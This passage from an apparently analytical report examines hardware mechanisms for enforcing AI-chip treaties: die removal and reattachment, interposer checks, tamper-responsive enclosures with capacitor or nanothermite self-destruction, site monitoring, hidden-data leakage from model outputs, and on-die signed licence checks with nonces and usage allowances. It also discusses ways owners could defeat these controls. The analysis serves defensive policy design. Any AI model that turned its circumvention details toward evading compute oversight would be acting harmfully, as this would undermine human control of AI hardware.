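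The joints under a die are much closer together than those on a board, where solder balls are roughly a millimetre apart. In a 2026 article on Intel's packaging technology, the research firm SemiAnalysis reports that Intel is validating large packages with bumps 35 or 36 micrometres apart and testing a version with 25. At 36 micrometres, a fully covered square centimetre would hold about 77,000 joints. Below 25 micrometres, each bump has so little solder that neighbouring joints touch, or fail to connect, much more often. Factories have these problems with clean, new parts, and someone reattaching a used die would have them too, on a surface that still carried old solder and resin.

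Underfill is a resin that manufacturers let flow between the die and the interposer, where it hardens around the microbumps. It spreads the stress that builds up when parts expand by different amounts as the chip heats and cools. Heating the package melts the solder but not ordinary underfill, so the attacker also has to break or dissolve the resin to free the die.

Several things can go wrong at that point. The resin can pull off the die's wiring and the fragile insulating layers around it. The die or interposer can crack. Heat can damage the memory stacks, which are made of many thin dies. The attacker can't fully test the freed die until it is on a new interposer with working memory, so each failure may waste new parts as well. Packaging companies test dies before assembly for much the same reason, since one bad die can force them to scrap everything attached to it.

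There is one reported case of people taking valuable parts out of packages like these. The United States bans exports of high-bandwidth memory to China when it ships alone, but allows it inside chips that stay below a performance limit. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* alleges that Samsung's distributor CoAsia Electronics supplied memory to Faraday, a chip design company, which had a packaging company put it next to a cheap logic die and then shipped the packages to China, where buyers could unsolder the memory and reuse it. SemiAnalysis thinks the assemblers made this easy on purpose by using very weak solder that melts at a low temperature.

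This doesn't show that anyone can take apart an ordinary package. If the account is right, the assemblers wanted the memory to come out, and nobody needed the cheap die to survive. An attacker trying to free an accelerator does need the die to survive, because it is the valuable part. If SemiAnalysis is right to infer that weak solder was used, normal joints may have been inconvenient for the buyers.

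The case does expose a weakness in putting a module inside the package. An assembler working for the cheating side could make the package easier to take apart by using a weak solder or leaving out the underfill, and an inspector looking at the finished product might not notice. The parties to a treaty would have to check the packaging line as well as the module.

### An interposer that checks the traffic

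*An Interposer-Based Root of Trust* (Nabeel, Ashraf and colleagues, 2019) proposes making the interposer itself the security device. It combines untrusted chips with trusted circuits in an active interposer, which contains logic as well as wiring. Every message between the chips has to cross it. *2.5D Root of Trust* (Nabeel, Ashraf and colleagues, 2020) presents a fuller version and simulates a system with 64 small processor cores. The interposer's circuits check each request to read or write shared memory and block requests that break the rules. They also assign each chip its identity based on where it is attached, so one chip cannot pose as another.

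In a follow-up review, *2.5D Root of Trust*, Williams, Nabeel and colleagues (2026) prefer this to a separate security die beside the others, because a security die can inspect only the traffic that reaches it, and a malicious chip may be able to bypass it. They also report that a related set of checks slowed a simulated 64-core processor by about 4 per cent on average. A trusted factory could make the interposer with older 65 or 90 nanometre technology, and the chips on top would not need to change.

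This resembles the flexHEG interlock, and it is attractive for a treaty because states could build the interposer themselves without trusting the accelerator's maker. The 4 per cent figure may not carry over to an accelerator, because an accelerator exchanges far more data with its memory than a 64-core processor does.

The larger problem is that the 2020 design by Nabeel and colleagues is meant to protect a system's owner from malicious chips, whereas under a treaty the main suspect is the user with physical access. The design assumes that trusted people assemble the system and that it runs in a trusted environment, and it does not cover physical attacks by the user.

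Using unmodified chips makes the design practical but limits it as a gate, because the chips can't detect which interposer they are on. A die that works on the checking interposer would also work on an ordinary one with the same connections, and a country able to make the checking interposer could make that too. So the protection comes from the microbumps and underfill, which make the die hard to remove.

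### Parts that are hard to replace

A module protects better if it is built into a part that the accelerator needs and the attacker cannot easily make. An interposer is a poor choice because older factories can produce one. High-bandwidth memory, which Petrie and Aarne suggest as a home for flexHEG logic, is better. Today's stacks have little or no programmable computing, but the main manufacturers are trying to add it so that some calculations can run without moving data to the accelerator.

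A memory stack that required a permission before serving data would help only as long as attackers could not get unrestricted stacks. An export ban may not be enough to prevent that, since SemiAnalysis alleges that memory reached buyers through a loophole even though exports of bare stacks were banned.

Another candidate is a link chiplet, a small separate die that handles the connections to other accelerators. Without it, an accelerator could still run alone, perhaps well enough to serve a smaller model, but it would be much less useful for training a large one, so the chiplet would mainly gate large clusters. How hard it is to replace depends on its connection to the accelerator. If the connection is proprietary, the attacker would have to reverse-engineer it. With an open standard such as UCIe, which the industry is developing so that dies from different companies can work together, a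 rival manufacturer could supply an unrestricted chiplet with little extra work.

Some accelerators make this kind of part much harder to avoid. AMD's MI300X stacks its computing dies on top of dies that contain the memory and link connections, and joins them with copper bonds instead of solder bumps. A module in the lower dies would control nearly everything the computing dies receive. To replace it, an attacker would have to undo the copper bonds and manufacture an advanced chip that fits. But AMD would have to design the module into the lower dies, so states would again depend on the accelerator's maker.

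### Chips that never receive a module

The later the module is attached, the more places there are to divert a chip that has none. If it is attached in the server, finished accelerators can be diverted from the board factory, the distributor or the warehouse. Attaching it in the package leaves only the bare dies exposed, on their way from the chip factory to the packaging plant. Petrie and Aarne similarly note that a chip-sized protective enclosure can be added early in the supply chain.

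Recent reports show that the later stages are leaky. *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026) relays a Bloomberg investigation that found an export-restricted rack of Nvidia's GB300 accelerators at a site in Shanghai and traced it to the server maker Gigabyte. The company that pledged the rack as collateral for a loan described its ties to Megaspeed, another firm in the report, as ordinary commercial cooperation. GamersNexus met a Chinese national in the United States who bought graphics cards, removed the GPUs and shipped them to Chinese companies.

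Smuggled chips are mostly finished products that left the supply chain after assembly, so a module fitted in the factory would have travelled with the rack. But inspectors can only retrofit modules to accelerators they can find, and a state would not declare its smuggled chips. Those chips would keep working without anyone rebuilding the board or package.

Diversion can be expensive, though. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, reports asking prices of up to $3.4 million for a server, five or six times the American price. At the usual eight accelerators per server, the markup is roughly $340,000 to $350,000 per accelerator. Buyers willing to pay anything near that markup for an unrestricted chip would have a strong reason to buy a gated one legally and pay someone to remove the restriction.

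### What it costs to free a chip

The cost of freeing one chip is the sum of a share of the fixed cost, the labour and materials, and the expected loss from chips that the work destroys.

cost per chip = F ÷ n + L + p × V

F is the fixed cost of developing the method and equipping the workshop, n is the number of chips, L is the cost of labour and materials per chip, p is the fraction destroyed, and V is the value of a working chip.

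Rebuilding 10,000 accelerators worth $50,000 each, about the black-market price of an H100, would cost an estimated $6,300 per chip, or about 13 per cent of the chip's price. This assumes a fixed cost of $10 million ($1,000 per chip), labour of $2,800 per chip and a loss rate of 5 per cent (an expected loss of $2,500 per chip). The labour figure is the top of the price range that Reuters found for repairs, and may be too low for a full transplant. The fixed cost and the loss rate are guesses.

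The table varies these assumptions. Its last two rows cover rebuilding the package, and every figure in them except the chip's value is a guess.

| Case | Fixed cost | Chips | Labour and parts | Loss rate | Cost per chip | Share of $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New board | $10 million | 10,000 | $2,800 | 5% | $6,300 | 13% |
| New board, fewer chips | $10 million | 1,000 | $2,800 | 5% | $15,300 | 31% |
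| New board, more failures | $10 million | 10,000 | $2,800 | 20% | $13,800 | 28% |
| New package | $100 million | 10,000 | $10,000 | 50% | $45,000 | 90% |
| New package, more chips | $100 million | 100,000 | $10,000 | 50% | $36,000 | 72% |

For a new board, the guesses don't change the cost per chip much. Doubling the fixed cost to $20 million adds only $1,000 a chip. For a new package, the loss rate matters most, and it has the least evidence behind it. The costs in the table are per chip attempted. The cost per surviving chip is about $6,600 in the first case and $90,000 in the first package case, which is more than the cost of a new chip.

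The loss term does not apply to a state that has left a treaty, because its locked chips are worth little to it. Such a state needs only enough surviving chips to cover its spending. In the first board case it spends $3,800 per attempt, so it comes out ahead if more than about 8 per cent of the chips survive. In the first package case it spends $20,000 per attempt and needs 40 per cent to survive, or 22 per cent with 100,000 chips.

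A fragile package therefore protects less against an openly defiant state than against a company. It still reduces how much computing power the state ends up with and slows the work down, and the delay may matter more than the expense. Together, the two Shenzhen firms could repair 700 accelerators a month. At that rate, they would need 14 months to repair 10,000 and about 12 years to repair 100,000. A state could build more workshops, or automate them as the RTX 5090 factory appears to have done, but it would have to do so before other states responded or prepare them in secret before leaving the treaty.

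## Sealed enclosures and guarded sites

The most serious objection to the replacement argument is that an enclosure could destroy the accelerator when someone opens it, leaving the owner nothing to move to a new board. To work, the enclosure must detect an attack and destroy the accelerator before the attacker can stop it.

### How an enclosure detects a break-in

The simplest enclosures only record that someone opened them. A tamper-evident seal is a tag, wire or coating that nobody should be able to remove and replace without leaving a trace. Petrie and Aarne suggest adapting the seals and round-the-clock cameras that inspectors use for nuclear material. They say attackers can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but think it would be hard to defeat the seals on a large share of a data centre's accelerators without anyone noticing.

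A tamper-responsive enclosure needs sensors that are always on. Designers usually surround the device with a fine conductive track, folded back and forth so that a tool cannot easily pass between the lines. A circuit continuously measures the track's resistance (how strongly it opposes a current) or its capacitance (how much charge it holds at a given voltage). Cutting the track changes both, and a metal tool can change the capacitance by coming close.

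Radio sensing covers the space inside the enclosure. A transmitter sends a signal and a receiver records how the walls and components reflect it. Moving a wall or inserting a probe changes the pattern. This could suit air-cooled accelerators. Petrie and Aarne propose walls of metallised foam that let air through but give a tool no straight path, with the radio checking the foam's shape. The prototype they cite had been tested only with metal probes, so it may be less sensitive to other materials.

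The physically unclonable function (PUF) described earlier derives a key from the mesh itself, so cutting the mesh destroys the key. It needs no battery, but generating the key can take seconds, while active sensors respond in something closer to milliseconds, so a PUF alone may react too slowly to an attack on a running device. The key also passes through wires and registers whenever the chip uses it, and laboratory instruments might read it there. Petrie and Aarne suggest placing those wires where no instrument can reach them without first destroying the PUF.

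Designers can add sensors for radiation, lasers, temperature and voltage glitches (brief disturbances of the power supply that make a circuit misbehave). If each sensor can trigger the response independently, an attacker cannot defeat the system by disabling just one. But each added sensor can also cause false alarms.

### Erasing keys leaves a working chip

Enclosures of this kind have protected cryptographic devices for decades. Banks, for example, keep keys in hardware security modules, which store them in battery-powered memory and erase them when a sensor trips. The keys are nearly all that is worth stealing, so a thief is left with ordinary electronics.

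An unmodified die needs no secret from the module to run its arithmetic circuits, which give the accelerator its value. The die may hold a key for signing reports about itself. Without that key, it could not prove its identity to a remote checker, but it could still train models at full speed.

The 2025 flexHEG design by Petrie and colleagues wipes the chip's keys, which is enough for verification because the chip can no longer sign claims about its work. Petrie and Aarne also suggest that each accelerator send a frequent "all OK" signal, so that inspectors know which ones to investigate. But an owner who no longer wants to prove anything loses little when the keys are wiped. Encrypting the stored firmware would not help for long either, since one leaked copy could revive every chip.

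To gate an unmodified accelerator, then, the enclosure has to damage the die itself.

### Destroying the chip without changing the die

Petrie and Aarne list fuses as one way to do this, but the manufacturer has to design them into the die. They also describe two methods that work with existing dies.

The first uses capacitors, which charge during normal operation. When a sensor trips, they discharge into critical parts of the chip at a voltage far above what the circuits tolerate. Petrie and Aarne consider this relatively simple to add to existing designs and a good option for retrofitting. It would need careful testing, though, because the surge has to ruin arithmetic circuits across the whole die, not just the contacts where it enters. Chip makers routinely sell large dies with some faulty units switched off, so a half-damaged accelerator could still be useful.

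The other method is to put a reactive material such as nanothermite on the chip's surface. A small electrical pulse ignites it, and the heat destroys the circuits underneath. In their 2024 interim report, Petrie and colleagues note that this disables the chip unambiguously and may also make it harder to reverse-engineer. They also warn that reactive materials could complicate manufacturing and be unsafe if badly designed. They would add the material during packaging, so the method suits new accelerators better than ones already in service. Operators would then have to ship, store and repair thousands of devices containing ignitable material.

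Both methods need energy at the moment of the attack, but an owner can unplug the server and wait before attacking. Petrie and colleagues therefore include a battery that keeps the sensors running, and their design treats loss of battery power as tampering. This works only if the enclosure acts while it still has enough energy to destroy the chip. Nanothermite has an advantage because it stores most of the energy chemically and needs only a small pulse. Capacitors slowly lose their charge, so the battery would have to keep recharging them through months of shipping and storage.

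The battery also limits how long the accelerator can be stored, since the chip would destroy itself once the battery ran out. Petrie and colleagues consider putting the battery outside the enclosure so that operators can replace it, but a careless technician or a saboteur could then destroy the accelerator by disconnecting the battery.

False alarms are much more expensive here than in a bank's security module, where the operator can often reload the keys from a backup. Petrie and colleagues require a tolerable false-alarm rate but don't specify it, partly because it depends on how designers calibrate the sensors. The high temperatures of a working GPU may upset that calibration. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 enclosed accelerators worth $30,000 each, and each enclosure raises a false alarm once in a hundred years on average. The operator would lose about 1,000 chips a year, worth $30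 million. If each enclosure raised a false alarm once in ten years, the operator would lose a tenth of its chips every year.

Someone might also trigger the response on purpose, and the 2024 report requires that nobody be able to do so maliciously at scale. A rival that found a flaw shared by all the enclosures might be able to destroy every chip in a data centre. A state would have to accept that risk before allowing such devices into its most important facilities.

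### Heat and repairs

Cryptographic modules give off much less heat than accelerators. All 1,200 watts from a B200 have to get through the enclosure. Designers can either put the protective layer between the chip and its cooler or enclose the cooler as well.

A layer between the chip and the cooler has to be very thin or conduct heat very well. The temperature difference across it is roughly

ΔT = (P ÷ A) × (d ÷ k)

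P is the chip's power, A its area, d the layer's thickness and k the layer's thermal conductivity. Petrie and colleagues use this formula to estimate that 700 watts from an 820-square-millimetre die would create a 42 °C difference across two centimetres of copper. With 20 °C outside, the die would run at about 62 °C, which is acceptable. At 1,200 watts through the same area, the difference would be 73 °C, but a B200 spreads its heat over two dies, so the difference would be only about half as large.

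Copper alone doesn't detect anything, however. Conductive meshes need insulation, often plastic, which conducts heat about a thousand times worse than copper. By the same formula, a tenth of a millimetre of ordinary plastic over the 700-watt die would add nearly 300 °C. The mesh on that side would need a much thinner insulating layer or an insulator that conducts heat better, such as a ceramic.

Enclosing the cooler avoids this problem, but the enclosure then needs openings. Air-cooled chips could use the metallised foam. For liquid cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest either running the pipes through a similar protective layer or keeping a closed loop of liquid inside the enclosure that passes its heat to a second loop at the wall.

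Broken hardware is the other practical problem, because security is better if nobody ever opens the enclosure. Cankaya and colleagues use Meta's records from training its Llama 3 model to estimate one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 GPU-hours. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs would have about 96 failures a day. At that rate, the average time between failures depends on how many accelerators share an enclosure:

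| Accelerators in one enclosure | Average time between failures inside it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7 years |
| 4 (one NVL72 compute tray) | 1.4 years |
| 72 (a full NVL72 rack) | 29 days |

Some failures clear after a restart, so technicians would need to open the enclosure less often than this. Still, a rack that nobody is allowed to open would soon contain failed accelerators. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spares. This is easier in an NVL72, where every accelerator connects through central switches, than in the grid layout of Google's chips.

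If each accelerator has its own enclosure, an operator can swap out a faulty unit much as it does now. Larger enclosures are quicker to design because they need less tailoring to each chip, and they can match standard racks. But an attacker who defeats one gains access to every accelerator inside it. Repairs also give an owner a plausible reason to handle the hardware, so Petrie and Aarne want maintenance rules that stop technicians from using repairs to hide tampering.

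### How far to trust an enclosure

The best evidence that enclosures work comes from FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules. Its highest rating, Level 4, requires a device to detect and respond to physical attacks from any direction. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with this rating, sold by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of them. Researchers did extract a key from an older IBM module, the 4758, but they did so by exploiting its software, without breaching the enclosure.

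This record is encouraging but limited. Manufacturers publish little about their physical defences, so outsiders have trouble judging them. Designers would also have to adapt the enclosures to an accelerator's size, connections and heat. Certification is little evidence that an enclosure would withstand an attacker with a state's resources. In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues called it unclear whether states could defeat the best enclosures. By April 2025, Petrie and Aarne thought that states "can likely compromise" them, but could not estimate the cost per device.

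Baker and colleagues list tamper-proof server enclosures as an open research problem. One expert they interviewed said that the security community had broken the guarantees of every hardware security module it had got hold of.

The work needed to open each enclosure matters more than whether a state can ever open one. If each enclosure takes a team of specialists several weeks, a state could not free 100,000 accelerators. The danger is that the state develops a method on practice units and then trains many people to use it. It could also tolerate a high failure rate, since freeing one in six of 100,000 accelerators would give it about as many as the 16,000 H100s on which Meta trained Llama 3.

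An external module in a destructive enclosure therefore restricts the chip only while the enclosure holds. A die removed intact will run unrestricted on any suitable board, because nothing on it depends on the module, and no later update can bring it back under control.

### Guarding the building

An unguarded enclosure has to withstand an attacker who may have months alone with it. Guards and inspectors can interrupt the attack or at least report it. Petrie and Aarne point out that, in the extreme case, the secure enclosure could be an entire data centre.

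*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a 2026 working draft, describes a system that relies on this kind of protection. Its evidence comes mainly from network taps, which copy the data passing along a cable. The taps feed the same kind of hash record and random audit as Cankaya and colleagues' gateway. The system is meant to identify every run of a model, so that states can check detailed rules, such as a ban on certain uses of an approved model.

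This design requires physical security. Monitoring would continuously cover who enters the data centre and which devices they touch, the taps' cabling, the outer perimeter, and any suspicious radio or acoustic signals from the servers. Inspectors would randomly check other items, including seals, sensors and the origins of monitoring devices. They would not have to look inside any chip. The draft treats full protection against a highly capable tamperer as unlikely in the near future, if ever, so seals and PUFs serve only as extra layers.

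The draft aims for a system that operators can install in weeks or months, for less than 10 per cent of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally less than 1 per cent. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), suggests that these targets may be realistic for part of the work. Its design combines cheap enclosures, sensors, jamming, unannounced inspections and physical security to stop servers from communicating through hidden channels. The parts would cost an estimated 1 per cent of the cluster's price or less.

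Many of the building's defences already exist in other settings. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which covers facilities that hold highly sensitive models, calls for entrance vestibules that stop one person from following another in, and for shielded racks. Those measures protect an owner from intruders, but under a treaty the owner is the main suspect and employs the guards, so the other side needs its own people or sensors on site.

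Baker and colleagues describe two kinds of monitoring device for such a site. Network taps would log a random sample of the data moving between racks, servers or individual accelerators, and inspectors would compare it with the work the owner declared. Analog sensors would measure things like power draw and temperature. Signs of hidden work could include declared jobs that seem too slow, chips that use more power than those jobs need, or measurements whose details look wrong.

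The owner may worry that these devices could be used to spy on it, so besides joint vetting of the design, Baker and colleagues suggest scanning the finished devices and physically limiting how much data they can send out. The inspecting state may worry that the owner has altered the devices, so it would put them in tamper-evident enclosures and regularly inspect a random sample. Tamper-evident cameras would watch the accelerators and the monitoring equipment, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's cameras do at nuclear sites. Inspectors could also compare the building with its plans during construction to check for hidden rooms.

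Monitoring from outside has limits even when nobody interferes with it. Baker and colleagues expect it to leave significant margins of error, which would be acceptable only if a small amount of undeclared computing did no great harm. Precise monitoring might require a device for every accelerator, millions in total. One per rack would be cheaper but less precise. The strongest taps would also have to read the links between accelerators, which are proprietary or built into the chips' packages, so manufacturers would need to redesign that hardware. A tap on encrypted traffic reveals little unless the owner shares the keys.

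Cankaya and colleagues propose a gateway that is meant to keep the results of secret work from leaving a data centre, though it does not directly stop the work itself. This is difficult because an owner can hide information in the small random variations of a model's answers. They estimate that a cluster of 200,000 GPUs running at full capacity could leak 40 megabits a second this way in the worst case, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the model's calculations exactly reproducible would prevent most of this leakage.

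Baker and colleagues also discuss tamper-proof servers that refuse to run work that breaks the rules. Unlike taps and sensors, these servers gate the hardware, and they would still work if the owner moved them to a secret site. But they need tamper-proof enclosures, which nobody has yet shown to work against a state.

### Why detection can deter a secret cheat

A state that wants to cheat without being caught faces a simple calculation, which the working draft takes from the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell. Cheating does not pay if

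d × L > G

where d is the probability of detection, L is what the state loses if others catch it, and G is what it expects to gain. The monitoring doesn't have to be perfect. If being caught would cost ten times as much as cheating would gain, a detection probability of just over 10 per cent is enough.

The more accelerators a state tampers with, the more likely it is to be caught. If inspectors examine a random 1 per cent of enclosures and always recognise one that has been opened, a state that tampers with 10 accelerators has about a 10 per cent chance of being caught. With 500, the chance is above 99 per cent. Even if the state repairs the seals so well that inspectors miss nine in ten of the opened enclosures they examine, tampering with 5,000 still carries a chance of detection above 99 per cent.

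These figures assume that each repaired seal has an independent chance of fooling the inspectors. But a state can practise in secret on copies of the equipment, as the working draft acknowledges, and may perfect a method that works every time. The draft proposes using several kinds of monitoring at once, so that the state has to defeat all of them on every attempt.

Inspectors also have to distinguish cheating from ordinary faults. In a cluster with 96 hardware failures a day, some monitors will fail or produce records that do not match. A cheater could blame a suspicious gap on a broken part, and an inspecting state that treated every fault as a violation would soon destroy the agreement. The draft therefore calls for tests to learn what normal errors look like, and for a procedure, agreed in advance, that gives inspectors more and more access until they can establish the cause.

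### When the owner cheats openly

Detection stops deterring a state once it has decided to break the agreement in public. The state has already accepted L, so raising d makes no difference. It can expel the inspectors, disconnect the taps and keep using the accelerators, because none of the monitoring equipment controls them. It can also carry out any results that the gateway had kept inside the building.

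Several proposals fall back on cutting power to the chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, requires owners to power off AI hardware when inspectors cannot get enough assurance about its use. In-person inspections or other approved methods would then continually confirm that it stays off. *The Closing Window* (2026) also treats powering off as a last resort, for use when states do not trust the monitoring. It notes that the owner loses the income from running existing models as well as the ability to train new ones, which makes restraint much more expensive.

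Koopmanschap and Barten's regime relies on the same fallback. Every accelerator would be in a facility where inspectors have physical access, and monitoring would include cameras, power and network measurements, and reruns of declared work. If doubts remained, the owner would power the hardware down under supervision. As a last resort, the operator could cut power to the whole facility from a single point. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to be enough to prevent violations at known sites, because complete shutdown is reliable even when the monitoring is uncertain.

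A site-wide power switch is reliable only if whoever controls it is willing to use it. An operator inside a defiant state would answer to that state, and the state could remove foreign inspectors who controlled the switch. Electricians could then reconnect the supply, which takes far less skill than freeing a die from its package. A power switch on a single board has the same weakness.

Inspectors would still warn other states, and the value of that warning depends on how quickly those states can respond. Meta's training run for Llama 3 took 54 days on about 16,000 H100s. A site with 100,000 H100s could do the same computation in about nine days if the work divided perfectly. Other states would have to impose sanctions, cut off supplies or take stronger action within that time to stop the run from finishing.

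The state could also move its accelerators. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably detect facilities above about 10 megawatts (roughly 10,000 H100s) but may miss smaller ones. A state that spread its accelerators across smaller buildings would lose some efficiency, but the other side would no longer know where to look or which power lines to cut.

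## The smallest useful key check on the die

Seals, guards and power switches depend on someone being able to reach the chip, or at least find it. A chip that stops when its permission runs out will stop even in a hidden building. According to the replacement argument, this works only if the die tests for something the attacker cannot compute or copy. The test can be small because the die only has to check a signature, count, and stop, without judging whether the owner is keeping the rules.

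### One security block

The most detailed published design is the security block that Petrie proposes. Petrie would put thousands of these blocks on each accelerator, to make them harder to disable, but each one works independently, so a single block is enough to show the principle:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero and the logic it controls does nothing.
2. A random-number generator in the block produces a 128-bit nonce. Other circuits carry the nonce off the chip, and the owner passes it to the authoriser.
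3. If the authoriser approves, it signs the nonce with its private key and returns the result as a licence.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key wired into its circuits. If the signature is valid for the current nonce, the block adds a set amount to the allowance.
5. Each operation that passes through the block lowers the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops the logic it controls until another licence arrives.

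This is a dead-man's switch. Petrie chose it because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip when its location is unknown and its owner has shielded it and disconnected it from the internet.

The block must control logic that the chip cannot work without, but that logic can be very simple. Petrie's smallest example is a switch that sends a data packet left if the first bit of its address is 0 and right if it is 1. O'Gara and colleagues divide any licensing mechanism into a licence, a meter and an action that throttles the chip. Here the allowance counter is the meter, and blocking packets throttles the chip.

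The signature protects the licence, so the messages can travel by any route, including a storage device that someone carries to the site. One block sends only 16 bytes per request, but a chip with 1,000 blocks would send 16 kilobytes. Petrie notes that this much output could worry operators of isolated data centres, who fear that outgoing data might carry secrets.

### Putting the signing key in a module

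The authoriser can be an external module on the same board that holds the private key, receives the nonce over a wire and sends back a signature. It can also do everything that the on-die block leaves out, such as reading the accelerator's traffic, keeping a log and applying a treaty's rules, and it can withhold signatures if the owner breaks those rules. An owner who removes the module can still supply power, firmware and data, but cannot produce the next signature.

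Who holds which key determines what the chip depends on. If the public key is part of the die's wiring, as Petrie proposes, the same manufacturing mask prints it on every chip. Every module then needs the same private key, and extracting that key from one module is enough to unlock every chip. If a remote authoriser keeps the private key instead, the module only carries messages, so a network cable can replace it.

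Cryptographic pairing ties each chip to its own module, so each chip needs a different key. In one arrangement, the module generates a key pair and never releases the private key. Technicians in a facility that both sides observe write the public key into fuses on the accelerator and lock it. The accelerator then accepts signatures only from that module, so someone who extracts a module's private key can unlock only one accelerator with it.

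The drawback is that a working accelerator becomes unusable if its module breaks down. A second arrangement keeps the public key in the wiring and uses it to check certificates, which are signed statements from a central authority that a particular module may license a particular chip. The block checks the certificate and then the module's signature, using the same circuit for both. If the module fails, the authority certifies a new one. The chip needs an identity number that the owner cannot change. Each certificate should also include a nonce from the chip, or the owner could keep using a module after the authority had withdrawn its approval. Both arrangements are standard cryptographic practice, not part of Petrie's design.

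Pairing also makes the enclosures that banks use for their keys much more useful. If the accelerator needs fresh signatures, erasing the module's private key stops the accelerator, so the enclosure only has to surround a small, cool module instead of a chip that gives off 1,200 watts of heat.

A valid signature shows only that something holding the key answered, since an owner could relay the nonces to a module elsewhere or to a copy.

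### What fails when one element is missing

Removing the block's elements one at a time shows which ones it needs. In each case, we assume the attacker can observe and change everything outside the block.

Without a nonce, every request is the same, so the owner can replay one recorded licence indefinitely. A short nonce is little better. Petrie puts the chance that a new 128-bit nonce matches one of 36 trillion earlier licences at about 10⁻²⁵. Petrie calculates that total from 1,000 blocks on each of a million chips, with two licences a day for five years. Those figures multiply to 3.65 trillion, and 36 trillion would take 10,000 blocks per chip, but the chance is negligible either way.

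A 64-bit nonce would be too short. A million chips with one block each would use 3.65 billion licences in five years. If an owner had copies of all those licences and a block that could produce a million nonces a second, the owner would find a nonce matching one of them about every hour and a half, and each match would allow half a day's work.

The nonce must never repeat, but it doesn't have to be random. Petrie also describes a block with no random-number generator, which makes its nonce from its own identity number and a count of the licences it has used. It keeps the count by setting one antifuse per licence, so 2,000 antifuses are enough for daily licences over five years. But setting an antifuse takes a high voltage from outside the block, and an attacker who cut off that voltage might stop the count from advancing.

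If the module is on the board, a predictable count also lets the owner send it the next thousand counts, store its answers and throw it away. To prevent this, the module would need its own count and a limit on how fast it signs. A random nonce avoids the problem because nobody knows the next request until the block makes it. The block must also discard each nonce once it accepts a licence for it, or the owner could present the same licence twice and double the allowance.

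Without an allowance, one valid answer unlocks the chip for good, and the owner can then discard the module. Such a check would stop a thief who took the chips before delivery, but not a buyer who broke the rules later.

Repeating the check at every start helps, but the owner can start the chip, remove the module and leave the power on. At the failure rate estimated from Meta's records, one per 50,000 GPU-hours, 10,000 accelerators would have about 260 failures during a 54-day training run. Even if every failure forced a restart and permanently locked the chip, about 97 per cent of the accelerators would finish the run.

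The allowance has to start at zero. If each chip powered on with an hour of work allowed without a key, perhaps to make testing easier, the owner could avoid the key check by restarting the chip every hour.

An owner who can replace the public key can defeat the check by generating a new key pair, installing its public half and signing their own licences. The firmware scheme in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* stores the key in the firmware file, under the manufacturer's signature, so the key is only as safe as secure boot. Petrie's later design wires the key into the die, which also avoids the risk that someone writes the wrong key into fuses after manufacture.

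Nobody can change a wired key if the private half leaks, and if the authoriser loses the private half, every chip stops permanently. Petrie suggests keeping encrypted backups in several places, requiring several parties to sign together, and using a different key for each batch of chips.

Finally, the block must control a function that no workload can avoid. If it controls only the circuits for one number format, programmers can switch to another. If it turns off only seven of every eight arithmetic units, the owner of 100,000 accelerators still has the equivalent of 12,500. Petrie proposes auditing the chip's layout to confirm that security blocks control every path for computing and moving data. A chip with a single block would need it at a point that all work passes through, such as the circuit that hands out instructions. A single point is also the easiest to cut, so the full design uses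 thousands of blocks.

### The minimum, and what lesser checks leave

The die therefore needs a source of new nonces, a public key that the owner cannot replace, a circuit that verifies signatures, a counter that starts at zero and falls with use, and a switch on a function that every workload depends on. It does not need a clock, a general-purpose processor, a secret key or any information about the rules.

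The table shows what happens when an owner removes the module from chips with more or less on-die cooperation.

| What the die does | What the owner needs in place of the module | What the chip can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; the module switches power or reset | An ordinary board | Everything |
| Waits for a signal on an enable wire | A piece of wire | Everything |
| Waits for a fixed password | A recording of the password, one per chip if the passwords differ | Everything |
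| Checks a fresh signature once and stays unlocked | Nothing after the first use | Everything |
| Checks a fresh signature at every start | Nothing until the chip loses power | Everything until the next restart |
| Checks fresh signatures repeatedly and counts use | The module's private key | The work left in its allowance |
| Checks an approval for every job | The module's key | The job already running |

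Only the last two checks make the module binding. The start-up check is borderline because it stops a chip that the owner has to move to another building, but not one that stays in place with the power on.

The enable wire and the password also add circuits to the die and require the manufacturer's help. A chip that can be unlocked with a piece of wire could therefore satisfy a treaty that required only "on-chip support" for a module.

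### Counting work, and the hoarding problem

Petrie's block counts operations. A licence that expired on a fixed date would be easier to administer, but the chip would have to track the date using a timing signal from outside the chip, which the owner can slow down or interrupt. Slowing the clock doesn't help the owner evade an operation count, because the work slows down with the count.

The firmware scheme in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* counts clock cycles, which every AI chip can already do. Cycles come closest to measuring time in use, which is a simple basis for regulation, and a chip can compare its several clocks to detect tampering. But if the counter and the arithmetic units run on different clocks, an attacker might be able to slow only the counter. Counting the operations that pass through the block avoids this. However, if the block counts data packets,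 a program that does a lot of arithmetic on each packet uses up little of its allowance, so the authoriser would have to base the allowance on the program that does the most arithmetic per packet.

An allowance measured in work does not shrink while the chip is idle, so an owner can save it up. If a monthly licence covers 30 days of continuous work and the chip is busy 60 per cent of the time, 12 days are left over each month. After a year the owner has saved 144 days of work, all of which can be used after licences stop arriving.

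Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring usage reports. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* suggests that regulators issue new licences only after the chip has provided signed evidence that it used the old ones. Either could work while the owner cooperates, but both add reporting circuits that inspectors have to trust.

A nonce already limits an owner's ability to hoard licences, because each licence fits only the block's current nonce and turning off the power erases the allowance. In the firmware scheme, licences are ordinary files that an owner can store, and the chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare fuse bits for recording which ones it has used. If a chip used one bit per licence and had 100 bits to last five years, each licence would have to cover about 18 days.

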